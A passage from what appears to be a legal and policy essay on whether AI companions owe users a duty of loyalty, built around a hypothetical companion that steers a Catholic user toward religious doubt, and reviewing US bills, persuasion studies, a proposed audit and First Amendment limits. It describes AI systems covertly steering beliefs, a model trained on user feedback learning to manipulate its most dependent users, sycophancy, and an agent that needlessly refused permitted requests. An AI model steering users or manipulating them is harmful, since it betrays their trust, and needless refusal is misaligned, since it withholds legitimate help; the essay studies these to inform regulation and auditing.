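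The gap probably comes from the bill's origins in privacy law. A best-interests standard suits data much better than it suits a user's religion. Hartzog and Richards, whose work on loyalty and privacy also favours that standard, proposed a model for legislators in their 2022 essay *Legislating Data Loyalty*. It has one general duty, followed by "subsidiary" duties on collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, persuasion and mediation. S 963 has the same structure and covers four of those five subjects, with persuasion appearing as influence. It adds duties about emergencies, dependence and identity for chatbots. The bill does not credit the essay, but the overlap is too close to be an accident.

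### Dependence, memory and consent

The duty to prevent emotional dependence goes further than the law of undue influence, which applies only once someone has abused that dependence. S 963 would require "reasonably effective systems" to detect and prevent emotional dependence. The bill does not define the term, so a provider could not tell whether a user who talks to her companion every evening and misses it on holiday counts as dependent.

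The bill's privacy rules would make the duty even harder to follow. Before storing or analysing a conversation, the provider would have to remove everything that links it to a particular user. But dependence builds up over months, and the provider can hardly detect it without following the same person's conversations throughout. The bill accepts pseudonyms, so the provider might keep a user's file under a code number, but it would have to reconnect the file to the user at each login.

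Read strictly, the same privacy rule would also limit what the companion could remember, which might protect her faith better than the duty about influence. But then the companion could not ask how her mother's operation went, which many users would hate. The bill's list of sensitive personal information includes health, bank balances and school records but oddly omits religion. The provider must therefore take care to keep mentions of her panic attacks out of its chatbot training data, but it need not do the same for her prayers.

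Under section 170-4, the duties between provider and user "shall be established through a terms of service agreement", to which the user must actively consent. If the duties exist only once the provider has written them into its terms, the provider can write them narrowly. A court would more likely hold that section 170-3 imposes the duties and that the terms must describe them, because 170-3 makes no exception for contracts. Even then, the bill's ban on waiver covers only the rights and remedies in its enforcement section. A provider could leave a user's right to sue intact but have the user agree at sign-up that challenging their beliefs was in their interests.

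The provider would need her renewed consent for any material change to the terms. That would improve on the welfare variant, in which the provider only notified her of the change by email in month five. However, an update that changed the companion's replies but not the terms would not require her consent.

She would also have to click through a notice at the start of each new interaction stating, among other things, that the chatbot has no personal preferences or feelings. In the ideology variant, this could mislead her because the provider has a strong preference about what she ends up believing.

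### Who could sue, and what happened to the bills

The state attorney general could sue on behalf of residents, and anyone who had suffered an "injury in fact", which in American law means a real and particular harm, could also sue. A successful user would receive the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus her legal costs. This would help a user who had given away no property, for whom the doctrine of undue influence provides little remedy. She would still have to convince a court that losing her faith, or the resulting distress, was an injury.

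The time limit is also more generous than the one that defeated Miss Allcard's claim after she waited six years. A user would have two years to sue from when she discovered the violation, or reasonably should have. If she learned in 2030 that the provider had rewarded doubt in training, the two years would probably start then. The attorney general could act even if every user was content with her new beliefs, as Bob was with his conspiracy theories.

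Burgin had already proposed all of this in Senate Bill 624, filed on 25 March 2025. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025) lists the same seven duties and the same rules on consent and lawsuits. S 624 had evidently not become law, because S 963 would enact the same chapters again with most of the dates moved back a year. The Senate referred S 963 to its Rules committee on 4 May 2026.

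Another senator, Sydney Batch, tried to attach the loyalty duties to a bill about minors' online accounts. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) repeats them almost word for word. It adds that families could recover more than $1,000 if a chatbot had helped a relative die by suicide. The Senate set the amendment aside without adopting it.

### The federal AI AGENT Act

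The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, is mainly about competition. It would let people appoint a "custodial user agent", software that deals with large online platforms for them. Amazon, for example, would have to give a customer's own shopping agent access. In exchange, the agent would owe the customer duties that the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes as "fiduciary-like".

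Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 21 July. He was its only sponsor, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it later that month. The duties the firm lists are largely the same as those in the draft.

The main duties are in section 3(g) of the draft. An agent may not handle a user's online interactions, purchases, financial accounts, content or settings in any way that:

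- benefits the agent to the user's detriment
- will foreseeably harm the user
- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations

The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, protect the user's data, keep records she can see, and get her specific permission before passing its authority to another system.

The draft's list of prohibitions is more useful than the summary in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, which describes the duty as acting in users' best interests. The prohibitions roughly match the three meanings of loyalty (freedom from conflicts, best interests and authorisation), and violating any one of them is a breach. The rule on conflicts is weaker than a trustee's, because a conflict is a breach only if the user suffers some detriment. Warner's office therefore expects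 that agents could earn commission through affiliate links, as long as they don't put their own interests ahead of the user's.

If these rules covered the test conversation, the ban on departing from the user's reasonable expectations would forbid the profit, ideology and welfare variants, because she expected company and instead got a deliberate effort to change her religion. In the welfare variant, the provider would violate the ban even if it proved that she was happier.

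The companion should be legally safe in the invitation variant, because she asked for the arguments and it followed her directions. But the ban on foreseeable harm is separate, and the draft does not allow anyone to waive the duties "by any form of user consent". If a court counted the loss of faith as harm, the companion might have to refuse her request. A sensible court would avoid this by holding that hearing arguments one has asked for is not a harm, but it would be better to write that into the bill.

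Apart from that difficulty, the rule against waiver is much stronger than North Carolina's. A court would have to ignore any term inconsistent with the duties, so a provider could not use a clause deep in a long contract to reduce what users can reasonably expect.

### Whether a companion's talk would count

The draft would probably not apply to the test conversation. It defines a custodial user agent as software that a user expressly authorises to interact with a large online platform on her behalf, and a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A companion that only talks to the user does not interact with anyone else for her.

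The draft doesn't define "online interactions", but in context the phrase refers to what a user does on a platform, such as posting or buying, and the agent manages those activities for her. The examples in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, also support this reading: online shopping, social media, personal finance and travel booking. A lawyer could still try to argue that the phrase covers the conversation.

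Suppose the Catholic user lets her companion manage her account on a large social network, and it hides posts from her parish group and shows her more from people who have left the Church. The duties apply because the companion is handling her content and interactions on a platform, and she has a good claim that it ignored her reasonable expectations. If the companion makes the same points to her directly, she has no claim under those rules. This boundary is strange, because eight months of personal conversation may well influence her more than a feed.

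A companion that also orders a user's groceries would be harder to classify. Some of the draft bill's duties are not limited to accounts and purchases. An agent may use the data a user provides only as reasonably needed for the services she has delegated, and may not use it for behavioural profiling. If the companion built a profile of which doubts upset her most, the provider might breach that rule even if the conversation itself fell outside the bill.

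The draft also counts AI services among the platforms that must admit outside agents, so very large ones could face that requirement. A user might appoint an independent agent to manage her settings on a huge companion service, for example to keep a "challenge my beliefs" option switched off. The agent would give her some protection from the companion, but the provider would still owe her no duty of loyalty in what the companion said.

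Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reads the draft as limited to commerce. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she notes that platforms could still favour themselves outside trade, including by promoting certain communications. The social media provisions make the draft slightly broader than that, but her description is right about a companion that only talks. Goodman also doubts that an agent can always work out what its user wants, because even shoppers weigh price against status and ethics. An honest mistake about those preferences, or about what kind of Catholic a companion's user wants to be, may be hard to tell apart from self-dealing.

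Balkin warned against treating software as though it had a will of its own, and the draft comes close to doing so by imposing its duties on the agent itself. It partly corrects this by requiring providers to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and by attributing a pattern of violations to the provider. Ill-judged remarks about the Resurrection repeated over forty evenings might count as a pattern, though a single remark would not.

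The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the law. It could remove a provider from its register of approved agents or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but not sue. Goodman worries that the FTC has become more political since the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire its commissioners. That would matter even more if the duties ever covered beliefs, because an agency under political control might pursue only companions that expressed views the government disliked.

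### Two other versions of loyalty

Warner's draft resembles an older proposal, the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii first introduced in 2018 and Congress has never passed. Its duty of loyalty would forbid an online service from using personally identifying data in ways that benefit the service to the user's detriment. Such a use would breach the duty only if it also caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or was unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

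Losing one's faith is neither a physical nor a financial harm, so the Catholic user would have to rely on the part about offence. That could work in the profit variant if the companion had used a prayer she had confided to unsettle her, since most people, religious or not, would find that repellent. The ideology variant is less certain because the provider might deny that winning converts benefits it. The clause would not cover the welfare variant, because the provider gains nothing. Like Balkin's version, it also does not cover replies that use no personal data.

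In a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a different limit, a duty to serve users' best interests "within the scope of the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". They worry most about agents such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, whose users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. They think disclosure helps but is not enough, partly because users may never see the options their agent rejected.

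A task works well as a limit on power. If the Catholic user asked an agent to plan her reading for Lent, it would have authority to choose books for that purpose, but not to covertly campaign against the Church. The task largely defines what the agent is authorised to do, even though the brief is written in terms of best interests.

But the brief is about agents, and a companion's user has delegated very little. "Keep me company" is barely a task, and it has no clear limits. In the welfare variant, a provider could claim that the task included looking after her peace of mind. The brief also gives priority to high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare. Religion has high stakes for believers, but legislators listing regulated industries would probably leave it out.

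### Whether the duty is too vague

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, criticized the North Carolina approach when S 624 was before the legislature. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* calls the loyalty duty's language vague and undefined by existing case law. It predicts that companies will overcorrect to avoid liability, making companions harder to use for minors and perhaps for everyone.

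ITIF's complaint about case law is only partly fair, though it holds for influence over beliefs. Courts have applied duties of loyalty for centuries, and *Meinhard v. Salmon* still helps in judging whether a provider may hide a profitable arrangement from its users. But the cases mostly concern property and business opportunities. A provider could not use them, or the definition in S 963, to determine whether encouraging religious doubt is against a user's best interests.

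Its prediction that companies would overcorrect is also plausible. The bill covers companies that earn little more than $100,000 a year, and one violation against each of 5,000 users would bring minimum damages of $5 million. A cautious lawyer might advise such a company to have its companion change the subject whenever religion came up. Neither the user in the invitation variant nor a believer who wanted to talk about her prayers could then have that conversation.

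ITIF prefers narrower rules, such as restrictions on virtual rewards that keep people online, clear disclosures, and a role for licensed professionals in designing and testing mental health chatbots. These rules are easier to follow, but they would not cover most of the test conversation. A rule about rewards might cover part of the profit variant, but not the ideology variant, where the provider doesn't care how long the user stays. A notice that the companion is not human would not reveal what its provider wants her to believe. A rule that providers cannot easily design around has to be somewhat vague.

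The bill's drafters could make it less vague, without making it so narrow, by dropping the condition about best interests and forbidding providers to influence users towards a particular result the users have not chosen. A provider would then have to ask what its users had signed up for, which it is in a good position to know, and could still discuss religion with anyone who wanted to. A legislature might keep the best-interests test for emergencies, where hardly anyone disputes what is good for a user. Courts would also have to decide whether such a rule was compatible with free speech.

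| Bill | What it protects | Reach over beliefs | Waiver | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina S 963 | Best interests affected by the data, labour or attention a user gives | Covers conversation. Probably reaches the profit variant; the ideology and welfare variants depend on whose standard of her good a court uses | Users cannot waive their remedies; less clear for the duties | Attorney general and injured users |
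| AI AGENT Act (June 2026 draft) | Users' interests and reasonable expectations when an agent acts for them on large platforms | Could cover a feed that an agent manages, but probably not a companion's talk | Banned, even with the user's consent | FTC |
| Data Care Act | Users' interests in how a service uses identifying data | Only if the provider uses her data, benefits from it, and causes material harm or serious offence | No rule in the loyalty clause | FTC and state attorneys general |

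## Whether steering can be detected and a breach proved

A loyalty law would help the Catholic user only if somebody could prove a breach. She, or a regulator acting for users like her, might have to show up to four things:

1. Her beliefs changed.
2. The companion changed them.
3. The provider's choices explain why the companion replied as it did.
4. Those choices were disloyal.

A claim for damages over a lost faith would probably need all four. A regulator that only wanted a court to stop the practice might need just the last two, which concern the provider's conduct.

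### Whether conversations change beliefs

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

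A month later, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. But that effect came from single conversations, and a companion can return to a subject every evening.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Personalisation added less than half a point on average. This should not reassure the Catholic user much, because the models knew only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, while a companion learns far more in eight months. Newer models may also be more persuasive, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than human experts do.

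Talking to a language model can also change how strongly people believe conspiracy theories. In two experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people described a theory they held about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk. Talking to a model that argued against the theory lowered their belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of information. An earlier experiment, described in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), found a similar effect that was still present two months later. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a theory to a model that argued for it or against it, and found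 that models can also increase belief.

Moral judgments are closer to deep commitments, but the evidence on them is more limited. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each participant then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. For four others, they had neutral conversations with a different chatbot.

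| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they may not have noticed that one was meant to influence them.

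The design has a weakness because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, arguing for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the result needs repeating with more people. Slightly changing one's mind about nepotism is also a much smaller change than leaving a church.

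Religious commitments are little studied. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models reply to people considering a change of religion, but left the effect on those people to further research. Trials of companions mostly measure other things. For example, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people who used Replika for three weeks and examined their social health and relationships.

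The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a partial exception, because it asked participants whether AI is really conscious. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions of the model scored 4.9 points higher on this belief than those who had talked to the colder ones. In a parallel trial with only one conversation, there was no reliable difference a month later. So regular conversations can change a belief when a single one doesn't, even if the model has no instructions to argue for it. However, the warmer versions talked as though they had feelings, and using an AI bears much more directly on beliefs about AI than on beliefs about God.

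### Whether the companion caused the change

People sometimes change their minds by thinking aloud, so an experiment on steering needs to separate that effect from the model's influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) has a good design for this. Some participants recorded their views on feminism by themselves, and others had a spoken conversation of up to twelve minutes with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to argue that feminism had gone too far, argue that it had not gone far enough, or take no particular stance. The recordings show the effect of reflection alone, and the conversations without a stance show what talking to a model adds. Any further movement in the other two groups comes from the instructions.

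The Catholic user has no such comparison. She would need to know what would have happened if she had written about her doubts in a diary for eight months, or confided in a companion whose provider had no stake in those doubts. Many people change religion without AI influence. Israelsen and colleagues cite a survey in which about 35% of American adults had left the religious affiliation of their childhood.

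Even a good study of many users might not prove her case. Suppose that 10% of Catholics who use her companion leave the Church within a year (r₁), compared with 8% of similar Catholics who use a different one (r₀). The share of departures that the companion explains is then:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (0.10 − 0.08) / 0.10 = 20%

As a first estimate, there is a 20% chance that the companion made the difference for any one person who left. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures alone, that would require r₁ to be more than twice r₀. If a million Catholics used the companion, 20,000 of them would have lost their faith because of it, and none of them could prove it from the statistics.

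Her own conversations might help. If she wrote in month two that she had never doubted the Resurrection, and in month eight gave reasons for doubt that the companion had supplied in between, a court could reasonably infer some influence. But the provider could answer that she had met the same arguments elsewhere, and she might not remember whether she had.

### Whether the provider's choices explain the replies

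The best-documented example of a provider's choices changing how a chatbot treats people is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI said the problem may have come from a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of good ratings in trials with users.

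A court would want these facts about a companion: what the company rewarded, what warnings it had, and why it went ahead. In this case, the public learned much of this because OpenAI published it. A user with only her own transcripts could not have worked it out.

A reward can also produce behaviour that nobody at the company chose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of models that developers had trained to earn "Love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. The model received more of these reactions as training gave them more weight, but the most heavily trained version also started ending conversations for no reason. In the profit variant, a provider could therefore truthfully say that it had never told the companion to raise doubts about God. The claimant's better argument is that the provider chose a reward that reinforced such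 replies.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rewarded it for agreeing. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward this, the model learned to recognise them from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed this behaviour, and using a second model to filter the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

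The experiment used artificial users, so it can't show how often commercial companions do this. But it shows that a provider's average results could look fine while its most dependent users get different responses. After eight months of daily conversation, the Catholic user may well be one of those dependent users.

Large studies of real conversations have found some distortion of beliefs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. They found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had become distorted.

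That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy and so could not follow a change over months. They also relied on signs such as expressions of regret, which a user who is content with her new beliefs would not give. Their category for values mainly covers people who let the model make their moral judgments, but a companion could steer the Catholic user without her ever asking it what was right.

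Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A provider that trains on those ratings may therefore reward conversations it should worry about.

### Proving disloyalty without proving harm

Under fiduciary law, the claimant may not have to prove the first two steps, because acting under a conflict of interest is a breach even without harm, as it was for Lange's trustee whose venture succeeded. In the profit variant, the user would have to show that the provider's interest in longer chats had shaped how the companion talked to her, but not that she had lost her faith or that losing it was bad for her.

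Under the rules Lange takes from fiduciary law, a provider must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect judgment, and if that fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. A provider could eliminate much of the conflict in the profit variant by removing chat length from its training rewards. To neutralise it, the provider might give decisions about the companion's behaviour to a team that is not responsible for engagement, record the reasons for those decisions, and let independent reviewers examine them.

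Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in AI than in finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can pay her a salary instead without having to change the advice itself. In a commercial AI system, engagement may be part of what training optimises, which leaves no unbiased version of the advice to recover. This may help the claimant, though, since a document listing the training rewards could be enough to establish the conflict.

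If a user proved a breach under the rule, a court might order the provider to stop or to give up its profits, but she would still have to prove the loss to be compensated for a lost faith. North Carolina's bill would also let a user sue only if she had suffered an injury. The rule applies only where there is a conflict, which is doubtful in the ideology variant and absent in the welfare variant. In those two, the claimant would have to prove the provider's purpose from its instructions, training data and internal messages. Trustees must keep records, and Benthall and Shekman suggest that companies processing data could have a similar duty. Without such a duty, a provider with poor records would be harder to sue.

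### The duty to know

Lange argues that, under the duty of care, a provider cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know devout users were losing their faith. A user who reads her conversations one at a time is unlikely to notice a drift over several months, but the provider can see it by comparing many users. A provider that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

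The law normally limits such a duty to reasonable inquiry, and a company will be tempted to say that more monitoring would cost too much. Lange proposes that outside reviewers test that claim. They would have no commercial ties to the company, would see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and could publish their findings.

Detecting steering seriously intrudes on users' privacy. To discover whether Catholics are drifting away from their faith, a provider would have to work out who is Catholic and how firmly each believes. A list of wavering believers would be valuable to advertisers and missionaries, and dangerous to the people on it in a country that punishes leaving a religion. Lange accepts that the duty to know gives the provider more power over users, because the provider has to observe them more closely.

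He also sees a loophole in which a company designs its system so that it cannot detect harm, then says it did so for privacy. He would let such a design limit what the company must find out only if the company's real reason was to protect users, not to keep itself ignorant. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a company that encrypts its users' conversations may easily have both motives.

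A provider could avoid some of this problem by monitoring the companion instead of its users. For example, it could count how often the companion raises doubts about religion unprompted, without scoring anyone's faith. The study of Claude suggests that this is practical, since the researchers used automatic classifications and summaries of groups of conversations without reading individual chats. Such counts would not show whether anyone's beliefs had changed, but the no-harm rule may not require proof of that.

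### The Loyal Agent Evals

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) is meant to measure loyalty in AI agents. Greenwood wrote a contract that sets out an agent's duties, put those duties into a model's instructions, and checked its replies in 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses. Seven fixed scorers check specific points, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before buying something. A language model then judges whether the whole reply matches what a loyal agent should have done.

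In April 2026, GPT-4o-mini passed the final judgment in all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. It failed the other seven by refusing needlessly. In one, a hungry user asked for a restaurant, and the agent replied that it could deal only with approved vendors such as Apple and Amazon. A companion with strict loyalty instructions might likewise refuse the user's request in the invitation variant.

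The conflict-of-interest scorer applied to only three scenarios, and the agent passed all three. In an earlier run, the scorer had also given a pass to a scenario in which it found no sign of a conflict. Greenwood corrected this by marking such cases as not applicable. An audit of religious influence would need the same correction, because otherwise a companion that always changed the subject when a user mentioned God would get a perfect score.

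The scenarios concern purchases, recommendations, data and legal compliance, so they do not test influence over beliefs. Greenwood also says that the tests do not cover long conversations or the incentives created by training, both of which are central to the test conversation. Scores depend only on what the agent does in its replies. Since the text on the user's screen could be the same in all four variants, no test of this kind could reliably distinguish the variants using a single conversation.

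### An audit of the test conversation

The study of faith and AI by Israelsen and colleagues is a useful starting point for a better test. They formed all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious positions and sent 20 models a message for each pair. Each message came from a lifelong member of one group who felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. A language model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people scored a sample of 28 replies, and their consensus agreed closely with the language model's scores.

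The researchers compared each religion's average score when someone wanted to join it with its average when someone wanted to leave. If the score for joining is higher, the model favours that religion. All 20 models favoured some religions over others, though they differed on which. On average, Catholicism did very well, because the models encouraged people to join and were roughly neutral about leaving. Atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses did worst. Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, since some religions are harder to join or leave than others.

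If ordinary models are neutral or better towards Catholics, a companion that keeps encouraging a Catholic to doubt is probably doing so because of something its provider added. But each test was a single message with no history, and the person had already brought up leaving. An auditor could extend the method to eight months of conversation:

1. Write simulated users who match in age, work, family and loneliness but differ in belief, for example Catholics, Muslims, Hindus and atheists. Make half of each group heavily dependent on the companion, in case it treats them differently.
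2. Give them the same events, changing only what has to differ. The Catholic prays for her sick mother, who dies. The atheist loses his mother too, and finds that his view of death is no comfort.
3. Have some users ask for the case against their own beliefs, while the rest never do.
4. Run every user through the companion, and also through the underlying model without the provider's persona, instructions or extra training.
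5. Ask people of several faiths and none to mark each reply that gives a reason to doubt the user's beliefs, without telling them which system wrote it. They should also note whether the user had asked, and whether the reply drew on something she had confided earlier.

For each belief c, let P be the share of conversations in which the companion raises an uninvited doubt. The auditor would calculate:

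D(c) = P(c, companion) − P(c, underlying model)

To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 5% with the usual statistical standards, the auditor would need about 430 independent conversations in each group. The real number would be higher because conversations with the same simulated user resemble each other.

| Variant | Likely pattern | Records that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | D(c) is above zero for most beliefs, especially where doubt makes chats longer | Training rewards for chat length or retention |
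| Ideology | D(c) is above zero for some beliefs, and zero or below for others | Instructions or training examples that favour an outlook |
| Welfare | D(c) is above zero mainly for users whose beliefs seem to distress them | Well-being targets or notes on an update |
| Invitation | D(c) is near zero, and doubts appear only after a request | The user's request in the log |

Comparing users of different faiths would miss a companion that unsettles all of them equally for profit, so the auditor should also compare the companion with its underlying model. If the provider trained that model, both could share the same slant, and the auditor should add models from other companies. The auditor also needs the records, because a companion that picked up a slant by accident could produce the same pattern as the ideology variant.

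Because this audit uses simulated users, it could show only what the companion does, not whether it changes anyone's beliefs. Measuring that would require real people, and it would be wrong to randomly assign Catholics to a companion that undermines their religion. But a provider could safely give a random half of consenting users a version trained without the suspect reward, and ask all participants about their beliefs at the start and several months later. If believers who used that version kept their faith more often than the other believers, the reward was probably changing what people believed.

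## Free speech and religious liberty as limits on a loyalty duty

Suppose an audit and the provider's records show that a companion has been steering Catholic users to doubt their faith. In the United States, the provider could still argue that a law against this violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion. The companion influenced its users only with words, and courts are much more suspicious of rules about words than of rules about money.

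### Balkin's constitutional argument

Balkin developed the idea of the information fiduciary partly to meet this objection. In his 2014 post, Balkin argued roughly as follows:

1. A doctor or lawyer generally has no First Amendment right to reveal a client's secrets or use them for personal gain. A stranger who learned the same secrets might have one.
2. The relationship of trust accounts for the difference.
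3. Some online businesses have a similar relationship with their users.
4. So the law may stop those businesses from using what they know about users against them.

Balkin thinks the argument can also work for professions that arose after the First Amendment was ratified in 1791, since some fiduciary duties are newer than that. He thinks the First Amendment cannot settle which businesses are fiduciaries, so a legislature or court has to decide that first.

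In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin applied the idea to the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 300,000 Facebook users had taken a personality quiz that gave a researcher access to the profiles of some 87 million people, which he secretly passed to a political consultancy. Balkin thought Facebook could be disloyal when it profited from uses of data that people would find unexpected and offensive. Making money from data was not disloyal in itself, since users more or less expect Facebook to show them advertisements for products like shampoo.

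This argument covers only the use of personal information, so it would not support a rule against sceptical replies that use nothing the Catholic user confided. Such a rule would need a broader first premise, that the law can restrict what a trusted professional says to a client as well as what he does with her secrets.

Justice Byron White came close to this broader premise in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about an investment newsletter. He distinguished someone who handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment about her individual needs from someone who publishes general advice. The government has more power to regulate the adviser. A companion that has answered one woman's questions for eight months resembles the adviser more than the newsletter. But White spoke for only three justices, and the Supreme Court has since moved in the opposite direction.

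### Khan and Pozen's reply

Khan and Pozen doubted that Balkin's argument would work in court. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Critics say the modern Court uses freedom of speech similarly, to block ordinary business regulation. Khan and Pozen recognised that surviving such "neo-Lochnerian" challenges was a major selling point of Balkin's proposal, but judged from the Court's recent decisions that this benefit was "probably chimerical". They also saw no clear reason why opponents of *Lochner* would want to defend regulation with fiduciary arguments. Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries* also denies that Balkin's approach has any particular advantage over legislation in resisting a First Amendment challenge.

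*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) had already cast doubt on Balkin's position. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about publicly funded services that included abortion. Unlicensed centres had to post a notice that they had no licence. As the legal scholar Claudia Haupt explains, a federal appeals court had upheld the law because it considered the notices "professional speech". The Supreme Court reversed that decision and refused to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category.

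### What the Supreme Court decided in Chiles v. Salazar

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who works with clients only through conversation. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's "identity exploration" or help with a gender transition. Counsellors who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. Two lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

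On 31 March 2026 the Court ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to her conversations, restricted which views she could express. Colorado could not avoid the problem by calling the conversations "treatment", because "the First Amendment is no word game". The Court sent the case back for much stricter review. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government normally must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts are even more suspicious of laws that favour one viewpoint.

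The Court recognised that a state can more easily regulate professionals' speech when it requires them to disclose factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech, or when it regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally. Neither exception depends on the speaker being a professional. A state may also argue that a restriction belongs to a long historical tradition, but it needs persuasive evidence. Colorado cited the history of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits, but the Court refused to combine these into a general power over "substandard care".

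Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Chiles was providing health care, which states have long regulated, and that a state does not lose the power to regulate care when the care consists of talking.

### What is left of Balkin's first premise

After *Chiles*, the broader premise is very hard to defend, because a relationship of trust does not by itself entitle the government to choose which opinions a professional may express. The narrower premise about secrets is easier to defend. The majority did not discuss confidentiality or fiduciary duties, and a state could show that both have a long history. But the history has to match the rule, and centuries of cases against trustees who bought trust property cheaply do not establish a tradition of regulating conversations about God.

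Some commentators expect *Chiles* to do much more damage. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* argues that even duties to give patients the information they need for informed consent must now meet the strictest test. That seems overstated, since the majority itself said that informed-consent laws usually don't have to meet it. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* more plausibly predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals tell their clients. A law that protected only children would not necessarily be safer from challenge. Colorado's law applied only to minors, and the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, criticises the Court for paying too little attention to this.

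The facts of *Chiles* are also closest to the invitation variant. By her own account, Chiles began without predetermined goals, did not impose her values, and worked towards the goals her clients stated. The Court repeatedly described the clients as willing, and it objected that Colorado did not let them consent to care that departed from the usual standard. A rule against steering users without their permission would allow such consent, which is an important difference from Colorado's law, but it might still fail because the Court's rule against viewpoint discrimination does not depend on whether the listener consented.

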